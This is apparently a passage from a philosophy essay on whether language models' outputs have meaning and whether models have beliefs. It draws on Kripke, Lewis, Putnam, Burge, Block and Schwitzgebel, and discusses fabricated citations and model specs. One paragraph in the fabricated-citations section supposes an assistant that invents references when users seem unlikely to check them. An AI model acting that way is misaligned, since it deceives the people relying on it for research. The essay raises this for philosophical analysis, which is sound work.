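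They acknowledge that this assumption comes from outside the model. Kripke's own answer to the sceptic was that a community's practice of correction determines which way of going on is right. They argue that a benchmark cannot replace this practice because it is only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". A teacher can correct a pupil's answer to a sum that no textbook contains and discuss the correction with her, which a list of questions and answers cannot do. The contrast is sharpest during a test, because in ordinary use people do correct a chatbot, and it often changes its answer.

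### Training, specifications and correction

Perhaps training can supply the standard that a model's dispositions cannot. In pretraining, the objective is to reduce the model's loss on each token of the training text:

loss = −ln P(the token that actually came next)

The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given context. If one text in a thousand continues with "Sydney" at a certain point, the ideal probability for "Sydney" there is 0.001. A model that then outputs "Sydney" once in a thousand conversations is behaving exactly as the objective favours. The objective measures whether a probability is too high or too low, so it gives no basis for calling that one answer a mistake.

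It also rewards a model for predicting other people's mistakes. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, includes many errors that native speakers often make. Models wrote these languages far better than they judged them. The paper suggests that a model tends to accept a common error as normal because it has learned how people write, "errors and all". Letting the error pass is wrong by the standard of an educated editor, even though the model is right to expect it by the standard of likely text.

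Post-training comes closer to providing a standard for assistants, because it rewards answers that people prefer. But people sometimes prefer a false answer, and we can call this a fault in the ratings only if we already have another standard. The ratings are also finite, so the same high scores may fit both "tell the truth" and "say what raters will believe", just as the woman's past sums fit both plus and quus.

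A developer can write the standard down instead. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then those of developers who build on its models, then the user's. Users and developers can override many of the defaults. A section on seeking the truth compares the model to a "high-integrity human assistant". Loi notes that Anthropic also introduced written principles for its models in 2022.

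An answer can be a mistake under a document like this however often the model gives it, because the standard does not depend on what the model does. The standard also allows a false answer to be a mistake when a user asks a geography question but not when the user asks the model to play an ignorant character. But it is mainly a standard for the assistant's role. It can require an assistant to tell the truth, but it does not make "Canberra is the capital" true or give the sentence its meaning.

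Written rules also need interpretation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, says that when instructions conflict, models should follow "the letter and spirit" of those with more authority. People usually agree about the spirit of a rule against helping someone build a bomb. Kripke's sceptic would say that the words also fit other rules, such as one that permits such help after a certain date. To exclude those other rules, we have to appeal either to what the writers meant, which raises the same problem, or to how people apply such rules.

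On Kripke's solution, we may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough and his wrong answers are not bizarre. The reason for appealing to agreement, according to *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026), is that with a purely private standard there would be no difference between seeming right and being right. Berg notes that agreement with others at least provides a clear criterion, but he calls such accounts flawed. If a whole community mistook cows for horses on a foggy night, for instance, agreement would make them all correct. Agreement can plausibly settle at most what "horse" means, and whether anyone has applied the word correctly depends on which animals are there.

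### Fabricated citations

Language models sometimes invent sources, and whether this counts as a mistake depends on the standard applied. Suppose a student asks an assistant for a paper on the calls of a rare frog. The assistant names two authors, a real journal, a year and some page numbers, but no such paper exists. The reply may be a very good continuation of the text, since a real reference would look much like it, but it is false as an assertion that the paper exists.

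If the assistant does this whenever a subject is obscure, a dispositionalist has trouble calling it an error. Just as "elm" seemed to mean elm or beech, the assistant's word "reference" would seem to cover both real references and plausible inventions. An interpretationist can also consider the rest of its behaviour. Suppose the assistant explains that references allow readers to find a source, withdraws this one when the student cannot find it, and looks papers up before citing them if it has a search tool. The best interpretation is then that it means what everyone else means by "reference" and said something false.

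Whether the assistant also violated the rational standard depends on what it believed. If it names a different paper each time the student regenerates the reply, it probably had no belief about any of them, just as it had no particular object in mind in the game of twenty questions. The reply would then not conflict with a belief about the paper, but it could still conflict with a belief about the assistant's own knowledge. The student could test this by asking, in a new conversation, whether the assistant can name papers on rare frogs from memory. If it says it can't do so reliably, it failed to act on something it believes by naming the paper.

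Claim B is most convincing when we compare the false reference given to the student with the same words used in fiction. If a novelist wants a reference to lie on an imaginary professor's desk, the invented paper is what she needs. An interpreter can tell the two cases apart by what the assistant says when asked whether the paper is real. If, on the best interpretation, the assistant is trying to inform the student, then the false reference fails by the assistant's own aims, and we need no further source for that standard.

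But the best interpretation might ascribe a worse aim. An assistant might cite real papers when the user seems likely to check them and invent papers when she does not. Its behaviour would make most sense if it aimed to satisfy users, whether or not the papers existed. An invented reference that the student never checks would achieve that aim. It would still be a mistake for something that people consult as a research assistant, because the student asked for a source and had good reason to expect a real one.

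## What the people who use a model contribute to its meaning

The student who asked for a paper on frog calls expected a real one because of what "reference" means in English. Other people gave the word that meaning, not she or the assistant. Claim C gives people a part in interpreting a model but mentions only the model's users.

A population may determine what a sentence means without determining what its producer believes. When a loudspeaker at a station announces that the train to Canberra is late, the sentence means the same to everyone on the platform and may be false, but the loudspeaker believes nothing. Similarly, people might determine what a model's sentences mean but have much less influence on the content of its own states, such as its beliefs, if it has any.

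Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues for treating the meaning of a model's sentences separately from the content of its states. He thinks a model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words stood for nothing would still learn to predict tokens and write new text of the same kind. He infers that pretraining does not direct a model's states at the world, which teleosemantic theories require for content. But a model that writes English uses words that already stand for things, so its sentences could have meaning even if its states have no content. Grindrod also doubts that post-training could give the states content, because GPT-3 wrote impressive text without it. This argument is weaker, since a little extra training might change what a model's states are about without improving its prose much.

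### Conventions of truthfulness and trust

In "Languages and Language" (1975), Lewis explained what makes a population use one language and not another. A language, in his sense, is a function that pairs sentences with the conditions under which they are true. English is one such function. Another is like English except that "Canberra" stands for Sydney and "Sydney" for Canberra. Both exist as mathematical objects, so some fact about English speakers must explain why they use the first.

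Lewis's answer was that they have a convention of truthfulness and trust in it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains these terms, someone is truthful in L if she utters a sentence only when she believes that what it means in L is so. She is trusting in L if she believes what the sentences she hears mean in L. For this to be a convention, like driving on the left, it has to meet roughly six conditions:

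1. Nearly everyone in the population is truthful and trusting in L.
2. They believe that the others are too.
3. This belief gives each of them a good reason to be truthful and trusting in L.
4. They would rather have everyone conform than have a few people depart from the practice.
5. Some other language would have served them as well if they had all used it.
6. All of this is common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

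A model can meet the first condition only if it has beliefs. It also needs an aim, because Lewis, as quoted in *Lewis on languages and language* (2009), describes truthfulness as trying to avoid untrue sentences. An interpretationist who already credits an assistant with beliefs and aims can accept that it is mostly truthful in English. The assistant is also trusting, because it recommends different restaurants when a user says she is a vegetarian. The second and fourth conditions require attitudes to other speakers. If an assistant asks "Did you mean Sydney?" when a message makes no sense as written, an interpreter has some reason to ascribe such attitudes to it.

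The third condition is harder for a model to meet. A woman speaks English to her neighbours because they speak it to her, and if they all changed to Welsh, she would have a reason to change too. A model writes English because training set its weights, and the weights stay the same when its users' habits change. Within a conversation, it comes closer to what Lewis had in mind. If the user changes to Welsh, it replies in Welsh, and if she announces that "blue" will mean "urgent", it will usually use the word that way. Its use of a language depends on hers, but only with that user and only until the conversation ends.

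The fifth condition is easily met, since the model could have used another language, such as Welsh. The sixth, which requires common knowledge, may not be met, because many users do not think that an assistant expects anything of them. Even if it does, this is not common knowledge. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, warn that AI systems may be unable to take part in conventions of this kind. If so, and if using a language requires taking part in such conventions, a model cannot use ours as we do.

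Perhaps the users' half of the convention is enough. Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, restates the first condition for a single sentence. If s means p in a population, then ordinarily

speakers who utter s believe p

hearers of s come to believe p

If a model has no beliefs, only the second line can apply to it. People who read "Canberra is the capital of Australia" in a model's reply do come to believe it. But they also form beliefs that aren't part of what a reply means. Someone who reads a long and hesitant reply, for example, may conclude that her question was difficult. To pick out the beliefs that match the meaning, we have to appeal to the language she already shares with other people.

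Trust in the model may not be necessary. Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, notes that Lewis's earlier book *Convention* required only truthfulness, and wonders whether Lewis had a good reason to add trust. Sceptics would still understand a chatbot's sentences even if they believed none of them. So English gets its meaning from a convention among people, and users apply that convention to the model's sentences whether or not they trust the model.

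### How surroundings and other people affect content

Lewis's theory leaves open how particular words connect to things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, two communities could use the same language even if names were connected to their bearers by causal chains in one community and by speakers' ideas of the bearers in the other.

Externalism is the view that content depends partly on facts outside the speaker or thinker. In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, a woman on Earth and her double on the other planet could have used the word "water" in the same way and associated the same ideas with it. Putnam concluded that her word stood for H2O and her double's for XYZ, although neither woman could have told the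 two substances apart.

Tyler Burge extended this conclusion to beliefs in 1979. In his example, a man tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the man has a false belief about arthritis, and he accepts the doctor's correction. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and personal history, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for some pains in the thigh. There his belief would not be about arthritis, and it could be true. The two beliefs differ only because other people use the word differently.

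The man's readiness to accept correction is an example of deference, which means letting other people, usually experts, settle what one's words apply to. Deference also explains how someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still mean elms by "elm".

Lewis uses beliefs to explain what a shared language means. If Burge is right, this is a problem, because the man's belief about arthritis itself depends on the shared language. Henry Jackman argues that Lewis's theory requires speakers to be "conceptually autonomous", so that the content of their thoughts does not depend on how their neighbours talk.

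Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to AI. Their main example is a bank's program, SmartCredit, which gives an applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. She sees the network's calculations and still doesn't know why 550 is an assessment of her creditworthiness. The programmers trained the network to match scores that human assessors gave in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same program might have estimated people's political views. Cappelen and Dever compare looking for content only in the calculations to studying the threads of a banknote to find out why it is worth money.

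The comparison suits Lucie's score better than it suits belief. People can make a piece of paper valuable by agreeing to accept it, but whether they can give a machine beliefs in a similar way is controversial. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that internal states help fix content.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, make the externalist case for language models, based on the history of the words in the training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, adapt one of their examples before arguing against them. A pupil who has never heard of the mathematician Peano reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so her claim is false, but it is still about Peano. Although her only belief about him is wrong, she refers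 to him because she got his name from people who use it for him. A model got the name in much the same way, from training text written by people who use it for him.

Grindrod develops this idea using Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers can recognise the person named and add new information about him. Consumers rely on what the producers have passed on, as everyone now does with Aristotle. Grindrod thinks models have absorbed enough of this information to count as consumers, though they cannot be producers because they never meet anyone. He drops Evans's further requirement that a speaker intend to join in the practice of using the name.

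Grindrod's other account comes from Ruth Millikan, who holds that words survive because they are useful to speakers and hearers, and that a word's meaning depends on this history and not on the state of mind of whoever produces it. If an ant leaves a trail in the sand in the shape of an English sentence, the history of the words doesn't explain the shape. When a model writes the same sentence, it does so because of how people have used the words. Grindrod denies that this is also true of a simple program that picks each word by looking only at the one before. It is not obvious where to draw this line, because past use explains what both programs write, and the model has only picked up much more of the pattern.

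### One model on two islands

Suppose a company installs identical copies of a model on two islands. At first, people on both islands use "vegetarian" for food without meat or fish, as most of the model's training text did. Over the years, people on East Island begin to count fish as vegetarian, while people on West Island do not. The company never updates the model. Someone on each island then types "Is salmon soup vegetarian?", and nothing in the conversation reveals the local usage. Both copies reply that salmon soup is not vegetarian.

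On West Island this is true. The table gives the verdicts of different theories on the reply that appears on East Island.

| What fixes meaning | Is the reply true on East Island? | What does the model believe there? |
|---|---|---|
| A convention among the islanders, as Lewis proposed | No, because they count fish as vegetarian | The same as on West Island, because Lewis settles belief before language |
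| The history of the word in the training text | Yes, because the word keeps its old meaning | The history of the word does not settle this |
| Deference to the people around the speaker, as in Burge's example | No, if the model defers to the islanders | Something different from what it believes on West Island |
| The speaker's own intentions | Yes, if it intends the old meaning; if it intends nothing, the reply is neither true nor false | Whatever its intentions and other attitudes show, if it has any |
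| The best interpretation of what the model would say and do | Yes, as the model uses the word, unless it is trying to speak as the islanders do | The same as on West Island, unless it defers |

Mandelkern and Linzen hold that a model's words refer to whatever its linguistic community uses them to refer to. On this view, the reply could be true if the model belongs to the community that wrote its training text, or false if talking to people on East Island makes it part of their community.

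Suppose a woman who left East Island before the change comes back for a visit and tells a waiter that the salmon soup isn't vegetarian. Her sentence is false in the language the islanders now use, and the waiter may think she is confused about salmon. But she has no false belief about the soup. She is mistaken only about how the islanders use the word "vegetarian". The same is true of the model, if it has beliefs, since it would also explain that vegetarian food contains no fish. The islanders have changed whether its sentence is true without changing what it believes about salmon.

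If the woman stays and starts letting the islanders correct her use of the word, her beliefs may come to depend on theirs, as the beliefs of Burge's patient depended on his doctor's. So we need to know whether the model also defers to the islanders. An islander could explain the local usage and ask whether the model's first answer was wrong. If the model answers yes, it may have meant to use the word as the islanders do. If it answers that it was right in the sense it had in mind, it did not mean to use the word their way. A model that accepts any correction would not be deferring in the relevant way, since it would be giving in to whoever was typing. To check for this, the islander could make a false claim about local usage and show the model a stack of menus that contradict it. A model that defers to the community would follow the menus.

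Both copies respond the same way to such tests, because their weights are identical. If they defer, they defer to different people, so an externalist can credit them with different beliefs. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever point out that the classic arguments for externalism rely on facts about how we happen to behave, such as our disposition to accept experts' corrections. If people declined to defer, the arguments would not apply to their language. An interpretationist can agree, because a disposition to defer is part of the behaviour an interpretation must make sense of. On this view, users affect the content of a model's beliefs only if the model is disposed to defer to them.

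### Whose usage counts

The islands example contrasts present users with the people who wrote the training text, but developers could also contribute to meaning. Which group matters most depends on the kind of sign. In ordinary English, the number 550 has nothing to do with credit. It is a credit score because the bank set up a scale and trained a program to apply it. It would still be a credit score even if every customer who saw it in the bank's letters mistook it for a place in a queue.

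Developers have less power over ordinary words. Suppose the company states in its terms and conditions that "vegetarian" includes fish when its assistant uses it. Someone on West Island who has not read them will still take "This soup is vegetarian" to mean that it contains no fish, and she will be right to complain if it does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point about people. A speaker in Toronto cannot use "There is something in the boot" to talk about a car's luggage space if she has no reason to think Canadians will understand her.

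A model uses a word as it does because of how the people who wrote its training text used it, but those people did not all use words the same way. Some were British and used "boot" for the luggage compartment of a car, while others were Canadian and used it for footwear. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the conventions of English might fix what GPT-3's sentences mean. They also consider the stranger possibility that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" is affected by how Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, extracted and stored its text. They offer this as an example of how differently an AI system's words might get their meaning. The meaning would then depend on something that neither the writers nor the users know about, and it is hard to see what such a meaning would explain.

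When users disagree about what a word means, the conversation can indicate which meaning it has in the model's reply. If a user has written about her car's bonnet and tyres, an assistant that mentions the boot is using the word as she does. If another user asks what to wear in the snow, "boot" in the reply means footwear. The word can therefore mean different things in different conversations with the same model, as it can when a person talks to British colleagues in the morning and Canadian ones in the afternoon. The hard cases are those where the conversation provides no clue, as on East Island. There the users' language determines whether the reply will mislead them, even if the model's word has its older meaning.

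### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that any of these populations can give a model's outputs meaning. They argue that:

1. A sentence that someone or something produces has a literal meaning only if the producer has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models cannot have these attitudes.
3. So their outputs are meaningless.

Lederman and Mahowald start from a similar idea about new names but reason in the other direction. Since invented names seem to refer, they conclude that models may have intentions.

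Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take "bat" to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge what she said to be false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though her audience understands it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because the same marks and sounds could belong to endlessly many languages and they think only the speaker's attitudes can settle which conventions she is following.

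These attitudes need not be sophisticated. A child can speak English without the concept of a convention. It is enough that she has a concept of bats, the animals, that this concept corresponds to the word "bat", and that thoughts containing it explain what she says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even this much. A model breaks text into tokens that often do not match words, gives "bat" the same code whether it means an animal or a piece of equipment, and learns only to predict which token comes next.

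They still have to explain why chatbots are useful. They answer that readers give the outputs an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, as one might with the ant's trail. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly and reads "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". On their view, nothing makes "bat" mean the animal here. The user takes it to mean the animal because that fits her question and is more likely to teach her something. Mallory's account of chatbots as make-believe is similar.

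The first premise is too strong in requiring an intention behind each use of a word. Grindrod cites Emma Borg's suggestion that people may need intentions to set up a convention, but that those who later follow it may not. The example with Sita shows that a speaker's intention can settle what an ambiguous word means. A sentence without such an intention could still have a meaning, since the context may settle it instead. Grindrod also mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later parts of a conversation can help to fix what a word referred to.

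An interpretationist can use later replies as evidence of the model's dispositions. The user might ask what the bat eats. If the assistant answers "insects" every time she regenerates the reply, the best interpretation is that "bat" meant the animal. If it answers "insects" half the time and otherwise explains that sports equipment does not eat, the word was indeterminate, like the object in the game of twenty questions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are probably right about some outputs, but the answer about flying mammals is a poor example.

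Their second premise also depends on claims about how models work. "Bat" does enter the network with the same code in both uses, but attention then adds information from the earlier text, so the network can process the two uses differently. The shared code therefore does not rule out the model having two concepts, though whether processing the uses differently amounts to having two concepts is a further question. Their point that models learn only to predict tokens resembles the inference that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

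Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer Mandelkern and Linzen that inheriting a word from a community also requires an intention. They quote Saul Kripke, who held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, she is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps just a general intention to belong to the community, and that they know of no clear argument that models can or cannot have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that even a slight intention requires a concept that explains how the speaker uses the name, and that models have no such concepts.

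Behaviour is relevant to this dispute because Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that implicit attitudes show in what a speaker does. Suppose a user tells an assistant that her aardvark is called Napoleon, then asks where Napoleon died and what Napoleon should have for supper. If the assistant answers Saint Helena to the first question and ants to the second, it is distinguishing the two uses of the name. If it does this reliably across many such names, an interpretationist will ascribe to it an intention to follow the established use in one case and the user's in the other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would want to know what happens inside the model before agreeing.

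Shared names raise a problem for the proposal in *Making AI Intelligible* that a model's word stands for the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the information came from a famous boxer, the name would refer to him even when a model tells another Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to any theory that assigns a name the same bearer in every context, but it has less force if the conversation helps determine which Muhammad the model is talking about.

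Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject Lederman and Mahowald's comparison with photocopiers, because they deny that models preserve the meaning of the text they learn from. They imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on the same strings would have the same weights and give the same outputs. They conclude that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility, not to whether text is intelligible.

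But a photocopier would also make identical copies of a page of English and an identical-looking page of English*, and each copy would still mean what its original meant. So the fact that a model would give the same outputs in both cases does not show that they are meaningless, and it fits the externalist view that their meaning comes from their history. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still object that a model rearranges its material far more than a photocopier does, and may not preserve its meaning.

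People can also supply the intentions behind a model's words. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, notes that a user who asks a model to draft an email has something she wants to communicate. If she reads the draft, agrees with it and sends it, the email expresses what she means, even if the model chose the words. Her intentions contribute less to the meaning of the answer about flying mammals, because she asked the question without knowing what the answer would be.

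### Taking part in a practice of correction

Another argument for the importance of users is that nothing is correct or incorrect outside a shared practice. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, takes this idea from Wittgenstein and from Kripke's reading of him, in which Kripke solved the puzzle about "plus" by appealing to a community.

Fenoglio argues that in a conversation with a model, the people do all the correcting and bear all the responsibility. A model's sentence can be correct or incorrect only because people assess it by their own norms. The model is not a participant, because asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge and hold the speaker accountable for. Fenoglio treats this as a matter of standing, not ability, so no improvement in a model's behaviour could prove that it was a participant, though future institutions might give an AI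 system that standing.

This view fits the case of the fabricated reference well. The student loses marks if she cites it, and her teacher decides that it is unacceptable. But if people could make a system a participant by changing how they treat it, we would learn little about the system itself from whether it is a participant. Two assistants with identical beliefs and abilities could differ in standing because they worked in countries with different laws.

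Leighton allows for partial participation in language. On Leighton's view, models are sensitive to norms because they adjust and repair what they say when someone corrects them, but they are not responsible for following norms because they do not treat their claims as commitments they must answer for. Similarly, a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a biscuit is already using language, though nobody holds her to her word as they would an adult.

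Leighton also explains why meaning that depends on users is not simply up to them. Suppose an assistant says that a train leaves at three. People are entitled to treat this as a claim about the train only if their practice lets them challenge it and requires them to withdraw it when the evidence goes against it. If they see the train leave at two, they must withdraw the claim, however many of them relied on it. The users supply the contact with the railway that the model lacks. Critics will object that this explains how people use the sentence, not what makes it about the train, and will say that a causal connection or an intention is also needed.

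A model that changes its answer when corrected may not be sensitive to the norm behind the correction. A user can test this by correcting it once rightly and once wrongly. If the model says that Australia's capital is Sydney and she tells it that the capital is Canberra, it should change its answer. If it says "Canberra" and she insists on Sydney, it should keep its answer and offer to check. A model that gives way both times is responding to her insistence, not to a standard they share. Even a model that passes may say "Sydney" to another user an hour later, because the correction doesn't change its weights. A pupil who needed the same correction every hour might follow it each time, but she would be learning very little from her teacher.

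Sometimes no person makes the corrections. Fenoglio mentions an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which conventions emerged among interacting models, and denies that these are norms until people take them up. Suppose two ordering agents in a warehouse come to use "blue" for late deliveries. One applies the label to a delivery that was on time, the other points out the mistake, and the first changes the record. If the agents have beliefs and each keeps to the label because the other does, they come close to meeting Lewis's conditions. None of the warehouse's human staff has seen the label, so an interpreter who consults only them will learn nothing about what "blue" means. Claim C can accommodate this case only if its user population includes other models.

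## What the inside of the network adds

Suppose an engineer traces what happens inside the networks of the warehouse's two ordering agents when they write "blue". According to claim C, she may learn how the agents are likely to use the label, but no weight or activation she finds helps determine its content.

The weights determine a model's input-output behaviour, because together with the network's design they fix the probability of every next token in every context. The behaviour does not determine the weights. Consider a simple layer with ten hidden units, the small calculating elements between its input and its output. It computes

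output = v₁g(w₁x) + v₂g(w₂x) + … + v₁₀g(w₁₀x)

Here x is the layer's input, w₁ and v₁ are the weights leading into and out of the first unit, and g is a fixed function. If an engineer puts the units in a different order and moves each unit's weights along with it, the sum stays the same. There are

10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800

possible orders. Unless two units are identical, the layer therefore has that many settings of its weights that give the same outputs, apart from tiny rounding differences. Two such layers have about 13 trillion between them, and layers in real models have thousands of units.

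No sensible theory of content will treat these settings differently. An assistant does not stop believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia because someone has shuffled its hidden units. The shuffled network goes through the same steps, with the numbers stored in different places. But two networks can also reach the same outputs by different steps, just as one person multiplies by nine directly and another multiplies by ten and subtracts the original number. The dispute is over whether a difference in steps can affect what a system believes or means when all its dispositions are the same.

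### A table of every possible reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block defended psychologism, which he defined as the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. On this view, two systems can be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent because their processing differs.

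Block first improves the view he wants to refute. On the improved version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. He requires a capacity rather than a disposition because an intelligent being may be paralysed or have a reason to act stupid. The usual objections to behaviourism do not refute this version. A good actor can behave as if she were in pain when she is not, but it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could act intelligently whatever anyone said to it.

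Block's counterexample is a machine whose programmers have listed every possible conversation of, say, an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that remark and types the reply that comes next. After each later remark, it finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and does the same. Block concluded that this machine has no intelligence, because it only repeats choices that its programmers made.

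A list of this kind for a language model is easy to define. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of different inputs that are 20 tokens long is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

This is far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Each entry would give the model's probabilities for the next token after that input. Nobody could build the table, but it would have exactly the model's dispositions for inputs of that length. A larger table could match all of the model's dispositions, because the model can take in only so many tokens. This avoids an objection one might raise about a list for a person, that it runs out after an hour while she could go on talking.

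The argument does not show that language models lack beliefs. The small table has about 10⁸² times as many entries as a trillion-weight network has weights, so the network must compute most of its replies from shared parts. Block also denies that thinkers must work as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like us but whose minds work differently, for instance by translating sentences into a logical notation before drawing inferences from them. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call these Martians unintelligent.

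The table is a problem for combining the constitutive reading of interpretationism with claim C, because the two together imply that the table believes whatever the model does. Some philosophers would accept this implication. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that a Martian or a robot that behaved like a speaker would have as much right as a person to be credited with knowing what words mean, however its mechanisms worked. A defender can add that our reaction to the table is unreliable, because we tend to picture a filing cabinet and have little idea what to think about an object larger than the universe that can discuss its own earlier answers.

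The test that excluded ELIZA, which requires that ascribing beliefs improve on other explanations, would not exclude the table. Ascribing beliefs would predict the table's answers quite well, while the rule "find the right row" is useless to anyone who can't search 10⁹⁴ rows. An interpretationist who wants to exclude the table might say instead that the beliefs belong to whoever filled it in. If engineers filled it in by running an assistant on every input, the table is a record of the assistant's replies, and we should interpret the assistant. This is plausible, but it depends on the table's history, which claim C leaves out along with the weights.

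The most direct reply is to let the interpreter look inside. J. Robert G. Williams does this when he denies that a creature run by a table of responses would share Sally's beliefs. He can keep claim A, since the best interpretation still fixes content, but he has to give up claim C. The sentences the table prints could still be true. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would mean the same on its screen as in a station announcement, whether or not anything behind the screen believes it.

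### Belief as a surface matter

Schwitzgebel has recently defended the opposing view in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. Superficialism about belief holds that whether something believes a proposition depends entirely on facts near the surface, such as how it acts and would act, and not on its underlying design. Schwitzgebel counts Davidson and Dennett as superficialists. On their views, he says, a solid balsa-wood object would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted as a person with that belief does, though he grants that such an object is presumably impossible in practice.

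Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. An extravert is disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. Her brain explains why she has these dispositions, but someone with a very different brain and the same dispositions would be just as much of an extravert. He also imagines that Trina believes a pair of dungarees is hideous, while Jordan has the same dispositions but a different inner design, so we say he "schmelieves" it. We would soon need a third word for what they have in common. We would use it to work out what gifts to buy them and what they think of our clothes, which is what we already use the word "believe" for.

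Some critics think this is unscientific. Schwitzgebel cites Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who hold that a proper account of belief must describe the underlying architecture. He answers that such an account would be a science of human or perhaps mammalian belief, and that an account meant to cover aliens and AI systems should not depend on such details. This is a good reason not to require a human design, but Block does not require one. A theory could exclude lookup tables and still include people, Martians and neural networks.

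Krzysztof Posłajko objects that the ordinary concept of belief already involves more than behaviour, because people think of beliefs as stored inner states that cause behaviour. Schwitzgebel thinks ordinary thinking supports both this view and the view that beliefs are dispositions. People do say that someone acted as she did because of what she believed, but they also say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition.

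The story of Trina and Jordan shows that we need a word for shared dispositions, but the difference between them can still matter. In one of the two assistants that insist Australia's capital is Sydney, training has erased the information about Canberra, while in the other an added mechanism overrides it. Users have no reason to distinguish the two assistants, but an engineer who has to correct them does, because she must teach the first one the capital and need only remove the mechanism from the second.

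Schwitzgebel's own version of superficialism does not lead to claim C, because he counts conscious experience as part of the surface. Someone who says that the dungarees are hideous but feels delight whenever she sees them does not clearly believe that they are hideous. For AI systems he proposes a substitute, belief*, which leaves experience out. Roughly, a language model believes* something if it says so consistently when asked, relies on it when it is relevant, rarely denies it or claims not to know, draws the obvious conclusions, and doesn't change its answer without new evidence.

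When Schwitzgebel tried this in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reply first gave iron as the element two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, then a few lines later gave cobalt, which is correct. He concluded that models of the time did not generally meet the conditions, though they did for widely known facts such as the capital of France. An observer can check all five conditions without looking at the network's activations, and Block's table could meet them all.

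### What a state correlates with and what it does

Chalmers wants to use the inside of a network as evidence from the start. In his computational interpretation, one works out a system's attitudes from its algorithm, states and environment. The developers of an AI system have nearly all the computational facts about it, whereas nobody knows all the physical facts about a person such as Karl.

His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might record that it aims to win and that it assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen. No log could be complete, because attitudes arguably include endless dispositional beliefs. For example, anyone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia arguably also believes, in this sense, that Canberra is the capital or it is snowing in Peru.

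The interpreter needs a theory of what gives a state its content in order to turn the numbers in a network into a log like this. Chalmers finds two ideas in most existing theories: information, which concerns what comes before a state, and use, which concerns what comes after it. If a pattern of activation normally appears when a picture contains a cat, it carries information about cats. If strengthening the pattern makes the system talk about cats or go looking for them, that is evidence that it uses the pattern to represent cats. Chalmers places interpretationism with the theories that rely on use, since it works from what a system does.

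Neither idea seems sufficient alone. Information works well for perception but poorly for concepts like addition or democracy, which do not cause patterns the way a cat does. Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves several interpretations open, as with the woman and her umbrella. Many recent theories therefore combine the two.

Finding a concept inside a network also doesn't by itself show what the system believes. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when a text or picture concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But the concepts *kill* and *humans* may both be active whether a system represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. And a system that represents a group of people as unsuccessful might be describing their situation or aiming to bring it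 about.

Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress on the first problem. They trained separate probes to find names and countries in a network, and a further probe to find which name went with which country. With these they could read off that Greg lives in Italy, not just that Greg and Italy had been mentioned. Chalmers thinks present methods do much less to distinguish a belief from a goal.

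### Moving the Eiffel Tower and flipping a tile

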